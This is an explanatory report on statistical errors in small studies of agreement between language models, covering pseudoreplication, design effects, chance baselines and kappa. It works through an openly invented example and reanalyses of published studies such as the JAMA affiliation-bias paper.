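# Statistical pitfalls in small studies of agreement between AI systems

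## The typical small study and the claims made from it

Agreement between AI systems is the extent to which two or more of them give the same answer to the same question. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In an afternoon, a researcher can ask two models a handful of questions a few times each and collect several dozen pairs of answers. Studies of this size tend to report a high percentage of matching answers and support it with a significance test, an effect size and a comparison with human raters. The arithmetic is usually correct, but whether it supports the conclusion depends on assumptions about where the answers came from, which can be hard to check from a few dozen matching answers.

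### Why researchers measure agreement

One practical reason is that human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models and need to know whether a model can replace a human grader. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on software design, had two human reviewers check 852 criteria. The two humans agreed with each other on 89.6 percent of them, and a single model judgment agreed with a human on 89.9 percent on average. Kappa was 0.75 between the two humans and 0.74 between the model and a human. Kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds the chance baseline, divided by the largest amount by which it could. The chance baseline is the agreement rate one would expect if the raters' answers were unrelated from question to question.

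*Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a human standard in a similar way on a larger scale. Its benchmark for human-level performance was the average kappa between human annotators, 0.801, and it placed 27 of 54 model judges in its top tier. Results can also vary a lot with what the judges rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and model ratings of 300 behavior samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

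Other researchers study whether models share values, tastes or ways of describing themselves. Their finding is the agreement itself, with no human answer as a reference. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) counted the values that models expressed in scenarios that traded one value off against another, and found that models from one provider generally showed similar patterns. In *AI loves octopuses*, Harrington asked 22 models for their favorite animal 113 times each. Octopus made up 37 percent of the 2,486 answers, and Harrington concluded that the preferences were largely consistent between models and companies. Eric Schwitzgebel followed this up in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), with a study very close in size to the small studies this report examines. He put the same question to four models in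 ten fresh chats each and got "octopus" 37 times out of 40. He makes no claim of statistical significance, and suggests that the choice of models and the exact prompt may be among the reasons his share was so much higher than Harrington's.

Agreement between models is more central to the argument in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focusing, then asked about any direct subjective experience. Across 50 trials per model, the models reported experience in 66 to 100 percent of their answers. Six of the seven gave such reports in at most 2 percent of trials under any of three control conditions; the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, gave them every time even without the preparatory prompt. In a further experiment, the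 models described their state in five adjectives, and software scored how similar in meaning the adjective sets were. The average similarity was 0.657, against 0.587 to 0.628 in the controls. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be settling into a shared "attractor state", a stable internal configuration that different systems reach from different starting points. They assume that the companies trained these model families independently, which would make the convergence surprising.

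The most ambitious use of agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (2025) proposes a framework for validating answers by consensus among models when the correct answer is unavailable. Agreement is more convincing when answers are reached independently, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies diagnose why students had gone wrong in 100 passages of mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the labels that two human raters had settled on at only 0.524 to 0.597. All three tended to diagnose conceptual gaps where the humans did not. The human labels are no gold standard, since the two raters reached only 0.588 before they discussed their differences, but the strong consensus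 among the models did not show how well they matched the human diagnosis.

### A constructed example

The study below is invented. Nobody ran it, and its numbers are simple so that a reader can check every step by hand.

In this report, a question is one distinct item put to the models, and rewordings of an item count as the same question. A run is one query of one model with one question in a fresh session, so that no earlier answer can influence it. Researchers repeat runs because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness and may answer differently the next time. However, *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that most models answer yes/no items the same way on every run. A paired trial is one run of each of two models on the same question, scored as agreeing or not, and the agreement rate is the share of paired trials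 scored as agreeing.

In the example, models A and B answer 8 yes/no questions in 5 runs each. The researcher pairs the runs by number, A's first with B's first and so on, which gives 8 × 5 = 40 paired trials. Both models answer yes to questions 1 to 7 in every run, so they agree in all 35 of those trials and disagree only on question 8.

| Run of question 8 | Model A | Model B | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
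| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes |

A answers yes in three of the five runs and B in one. They agree in one run, when both answer no. Over the whole study, they agree in 36 of 40 paired trials, or 90 percent. A answers yes in 38 of the 40 trials and B in 36.

The pairing of runs on question 8 is arbitrary, because only the label connects A's first run with B's first run. If B's single yes had come in run 1 instead of run 4, the models would have matched three times on that question, and the total would have been 38.

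### The binomial calculation

Two models with no real tendency to agree could have matched 36 times by luck. To calculate how likely that is, a researcher starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption to test against the data, which is usually that there is no effect. In small agreement studies, it is usually that the models have a 50 percent chance of matching on any trial, just as two tossed coins have a 50 percent chance of landing the same way up.

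The p-value then measures how badly the data fit the null hypothesis. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true, although it is easy to misread it that way.

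The binomial test is the usual tool for a count of matches. It checks whether the number of successes in independent trials fits a stated success probability. Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. Three trials, each ending in a match or a mismatch, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences, all equally likely if the chance of a match is 50 percent. Only one sequence has three matches, so its probability is 1/8.

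The same method applies to 40 trials, which have 2^40, or 1,099,511,627,776, possible sequences. The p-value covers the observed result and anything more extreme, so we count the sequences with at least 36 matches. A sequence with exactly 36 matches has 4 mismatches, which can be placed among the 40 trials in (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 91,390 ways. The same rule gives the other rows.

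| Matches | Mismatches | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 91,390 |
| 37 | 3 | 9,880 |
| 38 | 2 | 780 |
| 39 | 1 | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 36 or more | 4 or fewer | 102,091 |

Dividing 102,091 by 1,099,511,627,776 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.000000093, which covers only surprisingly high agreement. A two-sided test also covers agreement equally far below 50 percent, here 4 matches or fewer. Because the success probability is one half, the distribution is symmetric, so the researcher doubles the figure and gets 0.000000186, or about 2 in 10 million.

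The test also works for rates other than 50 percent. For any success probability p, the chance of exactly k matches in n trials is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If the true rate is 80 percent, the chance of 36 or more matches in 40 is 0.076, or 0.15 when doubled, which is unremarkable. If the true rate is 70 percent, the chance is 0.0026, or 0.005 when doubled. The rates with a p-value above 0.05 run from about 76 to 97 percent, and this range is a 95 percent confidence interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe intervals in this way and stress that over many valid applications of the method, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95 percent therefore describes the method rather than any one interval, and the method has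 to be valid for the data at hand.

### How the result appears in print

A paper on the imaginary study would probably report that the two models agreed on 90 percent of trials, significantly more than chance (36/40, binomial test, p < 0.001), with a large effect (h = 0.93), and that their agreement exceeded the 70 percent typical of human raters.

The h in that sentence is Cohen's h, an effect size, which measures how large a difference is, often on a standardized scale. It is the difference between two proportions after each is transformed to twice the arcsine of its square root. The transformation gives 2.498 for 90 percent and 1.571 for 50 percent, a difference of 0.93. By a common convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large. The 70 percent refers to inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same ratings when they judge the same items separately.

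Some published papers make claims of this general kind. *Cross-Model Semantic Convergence Across Independent LLM Architectures* reports over 95 percent similarity among 16 or 17 model instances, with a standardized effect of about 4.8. *Mapping the Mirror* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions are at least as accurate as human introspection.

### The assumptions behind the claims

The p-value is valid only if the 40 trials are independent. The calculation treated all 1.1 trillion sequences as equally likely, which is right only if the outcome of one run of a question doesn't help predict the outcome of the next run of the same question. The same problem can arise in much larger samples. Berg and colleagues compared 9,591 pairs of adjective sets in their experimental condition, but 139 sets are enough to make that many pairs, because each set pairs with the 138 others.

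The p-value is also valid only if 50 percent is the right chance baseline. Some authors estimate the baseline instead of assuming it. *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026), in which six models judged 190 combinations of literary character and role, compared its 82 percent agreement with an expected 55 percent and reported a kappa of 0.60. Even a five-point difference in the baseline changes how impressive a given agreement rate is, and the right figure may be much further from 50 than that. A tiny p-value cannot show whether the baseline is right because, as Greenland and colleagues explain, it tests every assumption behind the calculation at once and does not reveal which of them is wrong. A p-value of two in 10 million could mean that the models really do tend to agree, that the trials were not independent, or that 50 percent was never a plausible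 rate for two unrelated models.

The claim of a large effect depends on the same 50 percent baseline, since h measures the distance from it. Reporting an effect size is good practice because, as Wasserstein and Lazar warn, a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. But calling the effect "large" assumes that 50 percent is the right baseline and that a general convention for sorting effects into small, medium and large is meaningful for language models' answers.

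The human comparison assumes that the 90 percent and the 70 percent measure the same thing. This requires that the human raters had comparable items and answer choices, and that the two figures are on the same scale. A difference in scale is easy to miss because 0.70 is also a familiar benchmark for kappa. Cohn and colleagues chose a kappa of 0.70 as their benchmark before their analysis, and none of their models reached it against the human labels.

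## Repeated queries and the number of independent observations

The binomial calculation treats the 40 paired trials as independent observations. But 35 of them come from seven questions, each run five times, on which neither model ever changed its answer, so the last four runs of each question only repeated the match from the first.

Suppose the researcher had run each of the 8 questions once and found 7 matches. The two-sided p-value against 50 percent would be 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researcher then pasted those 8 results into a spreadsheet five times, it would hold 35 matches in 40 rows, and the same test would give a p-value of 0.0000014 without any new data. Repeated runs of a model can come close to being copies like these, although its answers can change from one run to the next.

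### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) called this mistake pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means using a statistical test to look for a treatment effect when the treatment has no real replicates or the replicates are not independent. If a researcher adds fertilizer to one pond, leaves another alone and takes 20 water samples from each, the 40 samples describe those two ponds accurately, but they can't show that the fertilizer made the difference, because any two ponds differ to some extent. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of 176 experimental studies, and in 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

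Hurlbert's 1993 retrospective on that paper, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, listed simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication as three of the most common errors in the field. The pond experiment is an example of simple pseudoreplication because it had one unit per treatment. A researcher who asks two models a single question 40 times and draws a conclusion about questions in general makes the same error. Schwitzgebel's octopus study also used a single question, but it avoids the error because it does not claim statistical significance.

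The worked example is closer to sacrificial pseudoreplication, in which an experiment has true replicates but the analyst pools the samples taken within them. Here the replicates are the 8 questions, and the researcher pools the runs from all of them.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The more alike the runs of one question are, the less information each repeated run adds. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question, and it equals the correlation between two runs of the same question. If the ICC is 0, two runs of one question are no more alike than two runs of different questions, and every run counts as an independent observation. If the ICC is 1, all runs of a question have the same outcome, and runs after the first add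 no information.

The worked example is small enough to calculate the ICC by hand. Score each paired trial 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Seven questions then have an agreement rate of 1 and question 8 has a rate of 0.2. The variance of these eight rates is 0.08, and multiplying it by the 5 runs per question gives the between-question mean square, 0.4. Within questions, only question 8 varies at all. Its five scores have a variance of 0.2, and averaging over all eight questions gives the within-question mean square, 0.025. With m runs per question, the standard estimate is:

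ICC = (between − within) / (between + (m − 1) × within) = (0.4 − 0.025) / (0.4 + 4 × 0.025) = 0.75

If each score has variance V, the sum of m independent scores has variance m × V. If the scores are correlated, each has a covariance of ICC × V with each of the m − 1 others, so the variance of the sum becomes m × V × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC). The factor 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, called the design effect, measures how far the researcher has overcounted. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

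In the example the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the 40 paired trials are worth 40 / 4 = 10 independent ones. Other values of the ICC would give these results:

| ICC | Design effect with 5 runs | Effective sample size of 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |

More runs per question would barely increase the effective sample size. As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by the ICC, which is 8 / 0.75, or 10.7. With 100 runs per question instead of 5, the researcher would have 800 paired trials but an effective sample size of only 10.6. Only new questions can raise this limit, which matters when deciding how to divide a fixed number of queries.

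Nine matches in 10 independent trials would have a two-sided p-value of 0.021. This is still below 0.05, but more than 100,000 times larger than the original p-value.

However, an ICC from eight questions is a rough estimate. All the within-question variation in the example comes from question 8, where a different pairing of the same answers would give three matches instead of one. The ICC would then be 0.25 and the effective sample size 20. With 19 matches in 20 trials, the p-value would be 0.00004.

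### One majority answer per question

A simpler remedy is to reduce each question to a single result before running any test. Both models' majority answer is yes on questions 1 to 7. On question 8, A's majority answer is yes (three runs of five) and B's is no (four of five). The majority answers therefore agree on 7 of 8 questions, however the researcher pairs the runs.

Eight questions have 2^8 = 256 possible sequences of agreement and disagreement. One sequence has eight agreements and eight sequences have seven, so if the models agree on seven questions, the one-sided p-value against 50 percent agreement is 9 / 256 = 0.035, and the two-sided p-value is 0.07. A two-sided test on eight questions can be significant at the 0.05 level only if the models agree on all eight or on none.

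Majority answers discard information, since a three-to-two split counts the same as a unanimous answer, and an even number of runs can produce ties. Researchers can partly make up for this by also publishing the counts for each question. They can also average the runs instead of taking a majority. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls aggregation a good first choice when the variation between runs is only a nuisance. Lin notes that if every group has the same number of runs, averaging is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model (a regression that estimates the variation between and within groups separately). Multilevel models are more useful when the variation between runs is itself of interest or the design is more complicated.

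Analyses based on the effective sample size and on the majority answers give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. With eight questions, the choice of method can decide whether a result counts as significant, so neither p-value provides strong evidence. Both still use 50 percent as the chance baseline.

### A reanalysis of 225,000 outputs

The same correction reversed the conclusion of a much larger study in the medical journal *JAMA*. In *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would favor medical research from prestigious universities. They paired each of 30 abstracts with 30 university affiliations, ten from each of three tiers of prestige. ChatGPT had supplied the list of universities. The model accepted or rejected each of the 900 combinations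 250 times, for a total of 225,000 decisions.

It accepted 38.4 percent of abstracts with a top-tier affiliation, 37.5 percent with a middle-tier one and 36.7 percent with a low-tier one. These differences were small, but with 225,000 supposedly independent observations they were highly statistically significant.

*Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data with a mixed-effects model, which allows decisions about the same abstract or the same affiliation to be correlated. It estimated an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.69. With 250 runs per combination, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.69, or about 173, so 250 runs carry as much information as 1.45 independent observations.

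The table gives odds ratios for acceptance with 95 percent confidence intervals. Each ratio compares the odds of acceptance in one tier with the odds in the middle tier, and 1 means no difference.

| Tier | Runs treated as independent | Correlation taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

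The estimates themselves moved slightly further from 1. They lost their significance because the intervals became six to seven times as wide.

Gallo and colleagues write that the correction essentially nullifies the study's conclusions. It removes the evidence for bias but does not show that the model was unbiased. They calculate that a study of this design had only a 33 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, whereas ignoring the correlation would have put the chance at 100 percent. More abstracts would have made detection more likely, and they suggest that the original researchers would have included more if they had calculated the study's power in advance.

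Pseudoreplication can also overstate the certainty that an effect is small. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* compares the 1.7-point gap between the top and low tiers with a 12.5-point gap among human reviewers, and suggests from this that language models reduce affiliation bias to a negligible amount. The wider intervals allow for a larger bias. For an abstract with a 37.5 percent chance of acceptance, an odds ratio of 1.22 would raise the chance to about 42 percent.

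### Whether runs are independent samples

Gallo and two colleagues had first raised the objection in a letter to *JAMA*, and three of the original authors replied. According to Gallo and colleagues, these authors suggested that repeated responses might count as independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness, and that the question needed further evaluation.

Each run starts in a fresh session, so the runs of one model with one prompt are independent, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. If the researcher only wants to know how often GPT-3.5 accepts this abstract with this affiliation, 250 runs are 250 independent observations, enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about six percentage points.

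But the original study was about affiliations in general. That is like drawing coins from a bag, each with its own bias, to learn their average bias. If one coin lands heads ten times in a row, it probably has a strong bias toward heads, so the eleventh toss is likely to be heads too. The tosses of one coin are therefore independent if its bias is already known, but correlated if the goal is to learn about the whole bag. Tossing the same few coins more often won't remove this correlation. Gallo and colleagues compare the study to asking one person, who has no memory of earlier answers, the same survey question 250 times and then analyzing the responses as if they came from 250 people.

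In the *JAMA* study, every abstract appeared with every affiliation, so a difference in quality between abstracts could not by itself favor one tier. Having only ten universities in each tier is a more serious limitation, because GPT-3.5 may have responded to particular names for reasons unrelated to prestige. More runs with the same names can't rule that out.

Which observations count as independent therefore depends on the claim, as Lin also argues. When researchers test variations of a prompt on one model, the prompt is the unit. When they compare models, the unit is the model. The worked example has a different sample size for each of three claims:

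| Claim | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A and B usually disagree on question 8 | Run | 5 |
| A and B usually agree on questions of this kind | Question | 8 |
| Language models usually agree with each other | Model | 2 |

The second claim also requires the eight questions to be a fair sample of some wider set, which may be hard to define if a researcher wrote them in an afternoon. Two models are far too few to support the third claim. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only, and models with shared origins may provide fewer independent observations than there are models.

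### Cases from 2026

The ICC of 0.69 comes from one task and one model, GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. More recent studies have made the same correction for newer models, with mixed results.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes the study closest in size to the worked example. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and had several AI review systems examine each piece three times, which gave 24 results per system. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews and another in 14. If all the reviews are independent, the p-value for this difference is 0.017. In a second comparison, the counts were 18 and 9, with a p-value of 0.019.

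The repeated reviews added little information. Four systems each reviewed eight pieces of code three times. In 21 of the 32 sets of three reviews, the system either found the defect every time or missed it every time. Kwon therefore repeated the comparisons with the piece of code as the unit, using a test that swaps the two systems' results for whole pieces of code in all 256 possible ways. The p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109. In the second comparison, one system did better on seven pieces of code and worse on one. A simple test on that count gives a p-value of 0.07, the same as for the seven agreements and one disagreement in the worked example.

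Kwon concludes only that a study of this size could not detect a difference between the systems, not that they are equally good, and estimates that the next study needs 12 to 25 pieces of code. The repeated reviews did help measure how unstable the systems were. Two systems began with identical prompts, but after this first stage one had found the defect in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20. Kwon had no record of whether the model version and settings were also identical, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

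Observations can also overlap when several models work on the same material. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents use more text to review lower-quality code. Three models reviewed the same pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Pooling their results would triple the number of observations without adding any pull requests, and the researchers document a misleading pattern that such pooling can create.

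One study analyzed three models separately on 465 pull requests from 246 repositories, allowing for correlation within each repository. For all three models, each additional point on a ten-point code quality scale was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent less text. The study describes these results as correlated replications of one estimate, not as one estimate from three times as much data.

Some findings hold after the correction. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of AI personas on 12 programming tasks, effects on the amount of text the model produced (p = 0.0074) and on the length of its visible output (p < 0.001) remained significant after grouping by task, but an effect on the correctness of the code was no longer significant (p = 0.116). With only 12 tasks, however, the corrected test is fragile. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, models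 answered each of 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 fictional biographies. Grouping the answers by question and by biography did not change the main conclusions.

These corrections often use clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error to allow for correlation within groups. Some researchers choose the unit of inference before they start. In the main comparisons of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) drew 50 answers to each of eight questions and used the question as the unit, because treating the answers as independent would have inflated the sample size.

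### Temperature and rewordings

Most language models have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Low temperatures tend to make runs of the same question more alike, which raises the ICC. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so in principle every run of a question should be the same. Five identical runs of each question would give an ICC of 1 and, in the worked example, an effective sample size of 8, just as if each result had been pasted into the spreadsheet five times.

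*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, and Gallo and colleagues name the GPT family as one where runs may differ. One reason is that rounding in long calculations depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and on a shared server this order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The provider may also update the model between runs. Such differences are worth reporting as a measure of stability, but they don't make a repeated question count as a new one.

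Raising the temperature may not produce much variety either. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate how strongly people from different cultures would express various emotions, and sampled each prompt 190 times. The answers varied so little that the researchers could not use analysis of variance, as the human study they were following had, because that method compares differences between groups with the variation within them. Higher temperatures had only a limited effect on diversity.

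Even when a higher temperature makes answers more varied, it adds no evidence about new questions. More random answers lower the ICC, so the formula gives a larger effective sample size, but each run is also a noisier measurement. A larger effective sample size is an improvement only if each observation is as informative as before.

Some researchers try to get more independent answers by rewording the question. Gallo and colleagues tested whether this works with data from an earlier study that used five prompting strategies for medical diagnosis. The ICC was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for identical prompts in the affiliation study. Varying the prompt did not make the answers independent, but the two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that rewording increases correlation.

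In other cases, a small change of wording has a large effect. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment with moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Lin also cites formatting changes that shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. If answers are this sensitive, a study with one wording per question may be measuring the effect of that wording. Rewordings are a useful check, but all rewordings of a question still count as one question. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) similarly groups each programming problem with its translation into another programming language. In the worked example, the researcher could replace the five identical runs with five rewordings and learn more about each question, but there would still be eight questions.

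### Copies that interact

The runs discussed so far could not affect one another, but copies of a model can when they debate or work together, as in many multi-agent systems and social simulations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether such copies still count as separate observations.

Each of the main simulations used eight copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B model with the same instructions and settings. The copies had to divide a budget. Half received one private briefing and half received another. In one condition, the copies held 30 rounds of conversations in pairs, only with copies that had the same briefing. In the control condition, they received the briefings but had no conversations. Every copy also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, at the start and at the end.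 The researchers added up how far each copy's scores had moved on the five personality traits, averaged these totals across the eight copies, and used that average as a single observation.

Questionnaire scores changed more in copies that had talked to each other than in copies that had not. The difference was 0.917 points in one budget scenario and 0.912 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait. With eight interacting simulations and five controls in each scenario, the p-values were 0.0008 and 0.0039. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, at which the control copies' scores did not change. In a smaller test, the average effect was positive for each of five other models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of interacting copies is one replicate, regardless of its size.

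Counting each group once is a sensible rule for designing studies, because copies in one group share a history and influence each other's answers. But the measured correlation was weak. The ICC between copies in the same simulation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, where a negative value means they were slightly less alike than copies from different simulations. Even the highest value gives a design effect of only about 1.9, so eight copies would count as a little more than four independent ones. These estimates are rough because they come from a handful of simulations per condition. Counting each group once is still the cautious choice when a researcher can't tell in advance how strong the correlation will be.

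It is also unclear how much of the change came from contact with other copies. In a further condition, each copy wrote the same amount of text on its own. These copies moved 0.69 and 0.71 points further than the controls in the two scenarios. The interacting copies moved 0.23 and 0.20 points further than these, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A long history may therefore change a model's answers even without a partner, which is a reason to start each run in a fresh session rather than ask all the questions in one long chat.

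If models A and B had debated before answering the eight questions, all 40 paired trials would have depended on the same conversation. To learn whether debate tends to increase agreement between the two models, the researcher would have to start new debates from scratch and count each debate as one observation.

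## Choosing the chance baseline for agreement

The chance baseline for agreement depends on how often each model gives each answer, as well as on the number of possible answers. Two independent coins that each land heads 90 percent of the time will match in 82 percent of tosses, with both landing heads in 81 percent and both landing tails in 1 percent. The binomial test in the worked example uses a 50 percent baseline, which treats models A and B as fair coins, but A says yes in 95 percent of trials and B in 90 percent.

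### Expected agreement and kappa

Call the share of trials in which A says yes *a*, and the share in which B says yes *b*. If the two models' answers are unrelated from question to question, both say yes with probability a × b and both say no with probability (1 − a) × (1 − b). Adding these gives the chance baseline:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In the worked example, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Two unrelated models with these answer frequencies would match in about 34 of 40 trials.

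The same formula can be rearranged as 0.5 + 2 × (a − 0.5) × (b − 0.5), which shows that the baseline is 50 percent only if at least one of the models says yes exactly half the time. It is higher if both models lean toward the same answer and lower if they lean toward opposite answers. *Why kappa?* (2022) plots the agreement between two unrelated raters with the same yes rate. Their agreement is 50 percent when yes and no are equally common and rises toward 100 percent as either answer becomes rare. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5 percent, so two raters who agree on 90 percent of items have done slightly worse than chance.

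Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, puts the observed agreement on a scale from the chance baseline (0) to perfect agreement (1):

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.29

A similar agreement rate can give a much higher kappa. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland describes 94 schoolchildren who reported in a questionnaire and again in an interview whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. The two answers matched for 91.5 percent of the children. About two thirds of the answers were yes, so the chance baseline was only 57 percent and kappa was 0.80.

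The new baseline also changes the result of the binomial test. If the true agreement rate is 86 percent, 36 or more matches in 40 trials would be unsurprising, with a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.000000093 for a rate of 50 percent. Both probabilities are one-sided and assume that the 40 trials are independent.

A table of the 40 paired trials shows what kappa depends on.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
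|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| A says no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The two models gave six "no" answers in total, all to question 8, and both answered "no" in only one pair of runs. With so few "no" answers, kappa is very sensitive to how the runs are paired, which is arbitrary. The pairing that gives 38 matches would raise it to 0.64. Comparing each of A's five runs with each of B's removes the dependence on pairing and gives an average agreement rate of 93 percent and a kappa of 0.50, but all of the agreement above chance still comes from question 8.

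### Questions that cannot reveal agreement

Majority answers avoid the pairing problem, but they vary even less, with eight yes answers from A and seven from B. The expected agreement is 1 × 0.875 + 0 × 0.125 = 0.875, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

A permutation test reaches the same conclusion without a formula for the baseline. The test shuffles B's eight answers and assigns one to each question. This keeps the number of yes and no answers but breaks any link between B's answers and the questions. The p-value is the share of all possible shuffles that produce at least as many agreements as the real data. Here B gave seven yes answers and one no, and A answered yes to every question, so every shuffle gives seven agreements and the p-value is 1.

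The researcher can keep the information from individual runs by shuffling whole questions, so that B's five answers to a question move together. In one of every eight arrangements, B's mixed answers to question 8 line up with A's mixed answers, which gives the observed 36 matches. The other seven give 34. The p-value is therefore 1/8, or 0.125, which is the lowest possible when the answers to the other seven questions are unanimous. Shuffling all 40 answers individually would repeat the mistake of treating runs as independent.

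A kappa of 0 and a p-value of 1 are not evidence that the models disagree. If one model always says yes and the other sometimes says no, kappa is 0 because the observed and expected agreement both equal the second model's yes rate. If both always say yes, expected agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). In that case, both models may be judging the items correctly, or both may say yes regardless of the item, and the only way to find out is to test them on items where the correct answer is no.

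Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by using questions with more varied answers. Suppose A said yes to four of the eight questions, and B said yes to the same four and one other. They would again agree on seven of eight, but the expected agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.75. B's five yes answers could fall on the questions in 56 ways, four of which give seven agreements, so the permutation p-value would be 0.07. If both models said yes to the same four questions and no to the other four, the p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014.

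A 2026 forum post shows how misleading lopsided questions can be. In *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, Hugging Face user leventbulut checked machine-generated labels for a collection of Turkish stories against a human volunteer's. One label marks whether a scene turns an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. The volunteer found this in 9 of 100 scenes, Grok in none, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40, a rule-based detector in 72 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The five kappas in the post range from 0.000 to 0.027.

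On this label, Grok never found the feature, so it matched the volunteer on the 91 scenes where the volunteer had not found it either. Claude found the feature so often that its chance baseline is only 27 percent. By raw agreement, Grok would appear to agree with the volunteer almost perfectly and Claude hardly at all, even though neither rater's labels had much connection with the volunteer's.

ChatGPT had the highest raw agreement in the project, 84.5 percent, apparently over all six labels. On five of the six, the volunteer's answers were lopsided, with 0, 1, 9, 96 and 99 positives in 100 scenes. As leventbulut explains, the 84.5 percent therefore mostly reflected how readily ChatGPT answered "absent". leventbulut concludes that four of the six labels were effectively untested because of the choice of scenes, not because of the models. Even the near-zero kappas are ambiguous, since one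 volunteer supplied all the human labels. The models may have missed the feature, or the definition may have been too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

### Biases toward one answer

Lopsided answers can come from the questions or from the models. If A and B answer yes to seven questions because yes is the sensible answer, choosing better questions would fix the problem. New questions may not help if the models tend to answer yes to anything.

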